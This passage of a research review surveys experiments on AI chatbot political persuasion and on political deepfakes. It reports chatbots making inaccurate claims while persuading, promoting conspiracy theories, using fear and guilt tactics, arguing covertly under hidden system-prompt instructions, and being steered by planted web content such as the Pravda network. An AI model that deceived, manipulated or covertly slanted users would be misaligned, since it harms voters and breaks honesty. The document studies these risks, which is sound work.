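Other researchers have found that targeting works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, across seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a small advantage for political advertisements matched to personality.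 Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested which advertisements worked on which people, then used the results to decide who saw which advertisement. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, this gave a significant advantage over untargeted messages, but only on some issues.

Much of the conflict comes from using one name for several different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, which is a weaker test than whether it changed their minds. Tappin and colleagues relied on evidence of what had worked on similar people, whereas GPT-4 had only a list of traits to work from. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not rule out effective personalisation by AI.

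The best estimate of the effect of personalization in conversations is the 0.4 points in the table above. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried adding the participant's own stated reasons to the prompt, training models on personal data, and giving personal data to the reward model. No method added more than one point, an effect far too small for an experiment with a few hundred people to detect. But these estimates cover only what personal data adds to a conversation that already adapts to the voter, since a chatbot with no data about a voter still answers the voter's objections.

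### Packing in facts

Information density is the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. It includes claims such as "the scheme cost £40 million last year" but not opinions such as "the scheme is unfair". Among the eight strategies, those that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion among all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models.

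A correlation like this could arise because better models both make more claims and argue better. Limiting a model's output is a more direct test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The models' advantage disappeared, though by then the debaters had also had eight hours of coaching and were a little better than before.

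Limiting length removes other material along with claims. However, when the researchers analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. Five to ten months later, 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is evidence against the possibility that a rapid stream of text persuades people by leaving them no time to object, because opinions formed that way should fade faster.

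Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested how much AI persuasion depends on facts. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted for at least two months. To find out why, they removed one feature of the conversations at a time in *Just the Facts* (2026). Participants described a theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The standard conversation lowered belief, on average, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. But when the researchers told the model not to use evidence or reasoning, it turned to analogies, stories and sympathy for people such as the victims of 9/11, and belief fell by only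 3.8 points. The researchers note that the election chatbots in Canada and Poland also lost much of their effect without facts.

In one of their experiments, halving the length of the model's replies removed about a third of its claims, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than usual. This seems to contradict the importance of density, but the experiment could not detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 8 or 9 claims would weaken the effect by less than 3 points, so the two sets of results are compatible. Relevance probably matters as well as quantity. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag stood out needs to hear that it had a rod along its top edge, and ten other facts about Apollo may not help. In a second experiment, a single message written in reply to the person's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of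 a full conversation.

Newer models may be supplying more facts without anyone asking them to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that used the same persuasion prompt. The two studies differed in other ways, so the newer model may not fully explain the difference. The petition experiments also showed that a conversation with more facts does not necessarily get people to act.

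### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

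The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 facts about bus subsidies may run out of good ones and start making them up. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive, though this evidence is limited because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a broader comparison of versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since training on successful conversations made the open models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

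The experiments with debaters suggest that listeners give true and false claims roughly equal weight. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). So on an ordinary political question, a campaign gains little by having its chatbot lie, but its audience is unlikely to punish it for lying.

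### Does truth have an advantage?

Both sides of most policy questions can find accurate evidence, but an honest advocate for a false conspiracy theory soon runs short of it, which makes such theories a harder test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

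| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

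When GPT-4o was not restricted to true claims, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

Falsehood helped GPT-4o promote the theories. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments reduced its success at promoting them by nearly two-thirds but barely affected its debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. But even when it argued for the theory as instructed, it had only 64% of the effect of the unrestricted version.

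The remaining effect is a large-scale example of paltering, or misleading with the truth. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which standard GPT-4o argued for a theory. Among the newer models, Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although its proportion of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

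Truth did better on other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level, although few people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life will get such a prompt and thorough correction. Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. After debunking, the share who would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

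All the participants began undecided, so these results do not show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic.

### Do manipulative tactics work better?

A chatbot can also frighten people or make them feel guilty. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and maligning other groups. In conversations about public policy, Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal and told not to deceive.

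This more than threefold difference had no measurable effect on people's policy opinions, or on their willingness to sign a petition or donate. In the other two subjects, finance and health, instructions to manipulate did make Gemini more persuasive on some measures. In finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, the instructions helped Gemini strengthen preferences that people already had, but not reverse them or get people to stake a real bonus. In health, the instructions led more people to switch their preference between two fictitious supplements. Compared with the information cards, Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health, so a reassuring result on politics is weak evidence about finance. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

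People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those whose conversations included attacks on other groups or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings were more likely to. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting, so the results don't show that frightening people backfires. The participants were also paid volunteers making low-stakes choices, and someone in distress, or attached to a companion app, might respond to guilt differently.

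## How much persuasion reaches people in everyday use of chatbots?

Little persuasion reaches people in everyday use of chatbots, because they seldom talk to chatbots about politics. In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that slipped political arguments into ordinary conversations had about a tenth of the effect of a single conversation devoted to the subject. People who ask a chatbot for political help are more exposed to persuasion, and the answers they get can be slanted even if nobody intended it.

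### How often people raise politics

In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, asked whom or what to vote for.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, found a similar pattern earlier in the year, using data that Anthropic had released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, which made it about as common as home furnishing and ranked it 66th of 189 topics. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Elections increased interest, though. In eight states with primaries in May, the share of conversations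 about politics rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later.

The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Chatbots may also have the most influence in these contests, as the experiment on the psychedelics measure suggested.

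Political use looks more common in surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Two in five of them had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That is about 3% of all adults, or 6% of chatbot users. Among adults under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

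The Pew and Anthropic figures are compatible because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. If 6 in every 100 users ask for voting advice once, and the average user has 600 conversations over the same period, those requests make up 0.01% of conversations. A tiny share of conversations can therefore include a fair number of voters who each asked once, just before voting.

Figures on chatbot use leave out people who see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters by the firm Change Research, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, the firm's account of the results, says many more were likely to see AI-written summaries at the top of a Google search.

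### The price of a conversation

A campaign that wants to use a chatbot to persuade voters has to get them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They built on the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance.

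Researchers found in their own survey experiment that a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later. To calculate a cost from these results, the researchers had to estimate how well each method would work outside a survey.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, this comes to $100 per person persuaded. For the chatbot, they assumed the full 5 points would remain, or one person persuaded for every 20 conversations. They then recruited people in three ways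 to see what a conversation costs.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

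The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because of the assumptions. If the median expert was right, the video costs about $7 per persuaded person. It costs less than every chatbot method as long as it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect outside the survey, even if the chatbot keeps all of its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the survey panel engaged with it more willingly than people who came from Meta's advertisements. The newer models that Kalla and others tested later in 2025 were about 50% more persuasive than a campaign video on the same issue. That would cut the chatbot's cost per persuaded person by about a third, to between $32 and $49, still far above $7.

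Another obstacle is that few people start a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds. The researchers call these changed minds votes, although they are changes of opinion about tuition fees.

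### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for an audience. It could change the system prompt so that the chatbot argues with users who came for something else. Researchers call this stealth persuasion, as opposed to overt persuasion, where the conversation is openly meant to change someone's view. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well stealth persuasion works.

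Researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join. Fewer than one in a thousand did. Before the experiment began, participants used the platform for four weeks, doing small paid tasks such as planning trips, so that they would know and trust it. They could also import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used.

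In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey a chatbot openly argued against their view in one conversation. The researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

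The chatbot was secretly instructed to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it, no more than once per conversation. Someone asking how to budget after losing a warehouse job might get a spending plan, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make it easier to get by between jobs. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, it fits many everyday subjects, and AI companies have a plausible interest in promoting it.

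Even so, basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about economics on the home page. By the end 60% had seen basic income mentioned. It appeared in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
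|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

All the changes are towards the side the chatbot argued for. The stealth effect of 0.034 is only just distinguishable from zero. The 1-point change in support can't be distinguished from zero, because its margin of error runs from a 1.6-point fall to a 3.7-point rise. Weekly surveys found no clear effect at any stage and no sign that one was building up.

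### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The 0.034 is an average over the whole stealth group, like the effect of being offered a conversation in the library example. The researchers divided 0.034 by the difference in exposure between the groups to find the effect of receiving an argument.

Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is less than the 60% who saw basic income mentioned, partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned it without arguing the assigned side. If the hidden instructions did nothing to people who never saw such an argument, the effect of seeing one was:

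0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, calculated from unrounded numbers. If rarity alone explained the small average effect, people who received the arguments should have moved about as far as those who had the overt conversation (0.36), but they moved less than a fifth as far. If half the group had received something as powerful as the overt conversation, the group average would have been about 0.18, more than five times what the researchers found.

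People who received more arguments weren't persuaded more either. The researchers worked out from each person's conversations before the experiment how often the hidden instructions would have produced an argument. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions didn't move any more than the bottom third's.

A more likely reason is that the arguments were short. Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, and a sentence or two at the end of a budget plan can include few of them.

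Timing may also matter. People answered the final questions immediately after the overt conversation, but the stealth group had often seen its last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening for an argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of receiving one was about 0.14, or two-fifths of the overt effect. These people were selected by what they chose to talk about, not at random, so this is only a hint that the effects of brief arguments fade within days.

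Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half used a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and half used one that gave both sides. Opinions in the first group ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than in the second. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. A concealed slant can therefore change opinions when the conversation is about the subject. This is worrying for people who ask chatbots political questions, though it is reassuring for the much larger number who use them only for other things.

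### Would users notice?

At the end of the eight weeks, the stealth group was more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The overt conversation's effect on people's sense of being persuaded was about twelve times as large.

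Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is bad for business, because a company that argues more often or more forcefully will drive users away. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The stealth group trusted the platform as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. Participants were paid to use the platform, which may have hidden a drop in use, so the experiment can't show whether annoyed customers would leave.

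Some aspects of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Opinions on the chosen issue should move easily, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to talk to the chatbot and added features that steered them towards economics. Other aspects made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive, though a company could. Participants had known the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information. The sample also leaned Democratic and was more politically engaged than voters in general.

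Small effects could matter because a company can reach all its users at once for almost nothing. If a million voters in a state use a chatbot and its hidden instructions shift 1% of them, those 10,000 people could decide a close race. But the experiment doesn't show this would happen, because the true effect behind its 1-point estimate could be zero, and the estimate concerns an issue that few people feel strongly about. Hidden instructions also leave traces in the chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could regularly send the same questions and check whether the replies change.

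### Slant without a plan

Having a chatbot raise a subject whether or not it fits is a poor way to persuade people, because it is easy to detect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately, and the episode was in the news within a day. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The episode also showed that one person with access to a system prompt can change what a chatbot tells all its users.

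A chatbot that leans one way when someone asks about politics is harder to spot. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants formed opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between services such as education and policing. Members of both parties moved towards a biased chatbot's side, even when it was not their own. People who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected.

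Like the trial on social media, this experiment guaranteed a political conversation, so it can't show how often a slanted chatbot changes people's minds in ordinary use. But it resembles the situation of a voter who looks up an unfamiliar ballot measure, because the participants wanted information and had few existing opinions to protect them from the slant.

Writing assistants can influence people who never ask them a question. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had been set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned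 the same way.

GPT-3 is obsolete, but later research has found the same effect. In two experiments with 2,582 people writing about social issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues again found that opinions moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants didn't notice the bias. Reading the same suggestions as a fixed list had less effect than receiving them while writing, so the information in them can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people come to hold a view by putting it into their own sentences. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

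The usage figures above may miss this kind of influence. A request for help with a letter to a councillor about a new housing development may be counted as a writing task rather than a political conversation, yet the suggestions could still affect what the person thinks. Nobody has measured how often everyday writing aids favour one side on such subjects, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

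Voters who want a recommendation can often get one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival on the city council. She had asked for tactics to achieve a stated aim and could check the sources, so this is closer to advice from a well-read friend than to manipulation, although the advice could still be wrong.

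The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots profiles of voters and asked which party suited each voter. In 56% of cases the first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, although more than a dozen parties held seats in parliament. One chatbot put one of these two first over 80% of the time. Some other parties almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their positions. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

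The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into left and right and then named the best-known party on each side. This doesn't look like a plan to help either party, since the two are opponents. But a voter in the centre who describes their views still gets a confident answer and comes away believing that one party matches them when another fits better, much as they would if the bias were deliberate. The Netherlands has long had voting-advice websites that use a fixed method, which anyone can check, to compare users' answers with the parties' stated positions. A chatbot's recommendation looks similar but doesn't come from a fixed method that anyone can check.

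The authority tested chatbots' answers, so its results don't show how many voters followed bad advice. The evidence on the American midterms has a similar gap. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. The factual errors may be the more serious problem. Voters can weigh advice about a candidate against everything else they know, but a wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting even if it doesn't change their opinion. In Pew's survey, two in five people who used chatbots for election information had asked about registration, polling places or postal voting.

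### Planting content for chatbots to repeat

Outsiders can also influence a chatbot's answers without access to its instructions. Chatbots are trained on internet text, and many search the web before they reply. Someone who publishes enough pages on a subject may therefore get a chatbot to repeat their version in a neutral tone to readers who never visit the original site.

A Russian network of websites called Pravda seems to be trying to get false claims into chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Few people read the sites, which suggests that the articles were meant for search engines and chatbots. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

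Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less disinformation when they asked four chatbots about similar claims for a 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The difference may come partly from the questions, since some of NewsGuard's assumed the false claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. The chatbots in the 2025 study cited Pravda mostly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these answers more to such gaps, called "data voids", than to any successful corruption of the models.

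If they are right, flooding the web with articles about a well-covered war achieves little, but a few pages on a neglected subject may achieve a lot. *The New York Times* reported in July 2026 that domestic politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them. Their technique, generative engine optimisation, adapts the practice of designing web pages to rank highly in search results. Much of it is legitimate, since a clear account of a candidate's policies helps both voters and chatbots. It becomes deceptive when a campaign sets up apparently independent sites to praise its candidate, or publishes an accurate but selective record of an opponent's votes in the hope that a chatbot will present it as complete.

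Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have a larger effect than the hidden instructions they tested. One reason is that planted material reaches people who have already asked about the subject, so it doesn't depend on rare chances to raise the subject in other conversations. Local elections look like the easiest target. A candidate for county judge may have one campaign website and no press coverage, and voters are especially likely to ask for help deciding in such contests, according to Anthropic's figures.

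## What do political deepfakes do to the people who see them?

Political deepfakes can make people believe in events that never happened, but in experiments they are not much more convincing than the same lie in text. They can also lower people's opinion of the politician shown, even among viewers who think the video is fake. There is much less evidence that they change votes or views on policy. Their existence may also help politicians dismiss genuine footage, though experiments have had mixed results on how well that works.

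### Telling real from fake

People often fail to recognise AI-made video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested viewers on clips of a single person speaking in public, some genuine and others made with one of seven recent video models. Viewers correctly identified 76.0% of the genuine clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. Leading detection software performed close to chance.

Suppose a feed of 1,000 political clips contains 50 fakes. At these rates, a viewer would catch 26 fakes and miss 24, but would also reject 228 of the 950 genuine clips, so nine in ten of the rejected clips would be real. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than participants asked to spot fakes, so they would reject fewer genuine clips and miss more fakes.

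The way a clip is made also matters. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim asked 87 people to judge 36 clips of historical scenes, films and nature. The participants got 60% right. They spotted 79% of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description, which is worse than chance. People may not realise how often they are wrong. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used videos about health, the environment and entertainment, found that people who were overconfident in telling AI videos from real ones also had a greater intention to share them.

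### Is video more convincing than text?

People tend to treat video as closer to direct experience than text, so a deepfake video might be more convincing than the same false story told in audio or text. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested this in autumn 2020 with a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some participants' feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text.

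The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the fake audio 44% and the fake text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis's summary, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack advertisement did. People aged 65 or over reacted more negatively to the false stories than younger people did, although they were just as good at detecting them.

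The same participants then tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips, and their success depended heavily on what the politician appeared to say. When Donald Trump appeared to announce his resignation shortly before the election, 89% correctly called the clip fake. Only 21% did so when Hillary Clinton appeared to make an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, found this reassuring because the fakes most likely to cause a scandal are also the hardest to believe, but it is reassuring only if disbelief protects the politician.

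Video technology has improved since 2020, and convincing fakes no longer require professional help. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (2025), Murphy, Ching and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with tools he found online. They showed 443 people false stories about Simon Harris, now the deputy prime minister, or the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that 6% of those who read a story as text said they remembered the invented event. The figure was 14% for those given homemade audio or video, and 25% for those shown a better video made with a paid service.

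That partly supports the idea that seeing is believing, but the effects on voting intentions followed a different pattern. The stories about Harris made people less willing to vote for him, while those about McDonald had no such effect. Hedrih puts the reduction for Harris at 23% with the paid video and 31% with audio alone. Murphy and colleagues give a maximum of 20%, so the exact size is uncertain, but both report that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. If audio alone can do as much damage as video, the visuals are probably not the main source of the harm.

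### Thinking worse of the politician

Viewers' disbelief doesn't fully protect the politician shown in a deepfake. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for up to a week. Some watched a genuine speech and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to deliver an extreme speech against immigration.

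Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. Opponents' opinions were already so low that they had little room to fall. Viewers' wider political beliefs did not change, and Americans who watched the Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

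By the end of the week, the damage had largely disappeared, but participants saw the video only once or twice. A second viewing further lowered Americans' opinion of Pelosi, although it did not make the video more believable. A real campaign could repeat a fake many times, or release one the day before people vote.

Participants who read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video believed the video even less, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. General advice on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect. However, a 2025 experiment by Dan in *The International Journal of Press/Politics* found that fact-checks did reduce the harm from deepfakes, so they may not always fail.

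Hameleers and colleagues made their videos in 2021 with voice actors, and the images had small visible glitches. With today's tools, the same speeches would probably deceive more people, so the finding that viewers saw through them is out of date. The damage might also last longer, because someone who believes that Pelosi praised the rioters has a continuing reason to think less of her. But even with better technology, the speeches would still be out of character, which was probably one reason people doubted them.

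When a deepfake is more plausible, people who distrust it can end up blaming the politician rather than the video. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber asked 601 people to explain their reactions to deepfakes in their own words. When people distrusted a plausible one, they mostly put it down to the politician being insincere.

### When viewers know the video is fake

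Viewers in those experiments had to judge for themselves whether a video was genuine. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told some viewers that the video was fake. They ran three experiments and registered their predictions before each one.

In the first experiment, 75 Americans read a warning that the video they were about to see had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". They then watched John Carter, a fictional local official, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group of 100 watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The average was −0.40 in the control group and 0.87 in the warned group.

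Of the 75 people who were warned, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, and their average rating was also 0.87. More than half of these 52 judged Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason. The warned group also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

The second experiment used the same confession with 275 Americans. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a new deepfake in which a fictional vegan influencer admitted that someone had seen her eating a burger. Both experiments also included a genuine recording of an actor reading the same script. The researchers falsely labelled this recording as a deepfake for some participants. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty because of the video.

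| What participants saw | Bribe | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, no warning | 90% | 83% |
| Genuine video, falsely labelled a deepfake | 66% | 79% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, labelled a deepfake | 47% | 56% |
| Video with the confession drowned out | 10% | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfakes were about as incriminating as the genuine videos. The warning helped considerably, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the fake confession. This is a problem for laws that depend mainly on labelling.

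The experiments have an important weakness, which Clark and Lewandowsky call "nested fiction". John Carter does not exist, so participants had to judge an invented man from a fake video within an invented story. A person can say a film character is guilty of murder without thinking the film is evidence of anything, and some participants may have judged Carter in the same way. The researchers found no sign of this in people's written explanations, but they couldn't rule it out. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas voters can compare a video of a real politician with what they already know.

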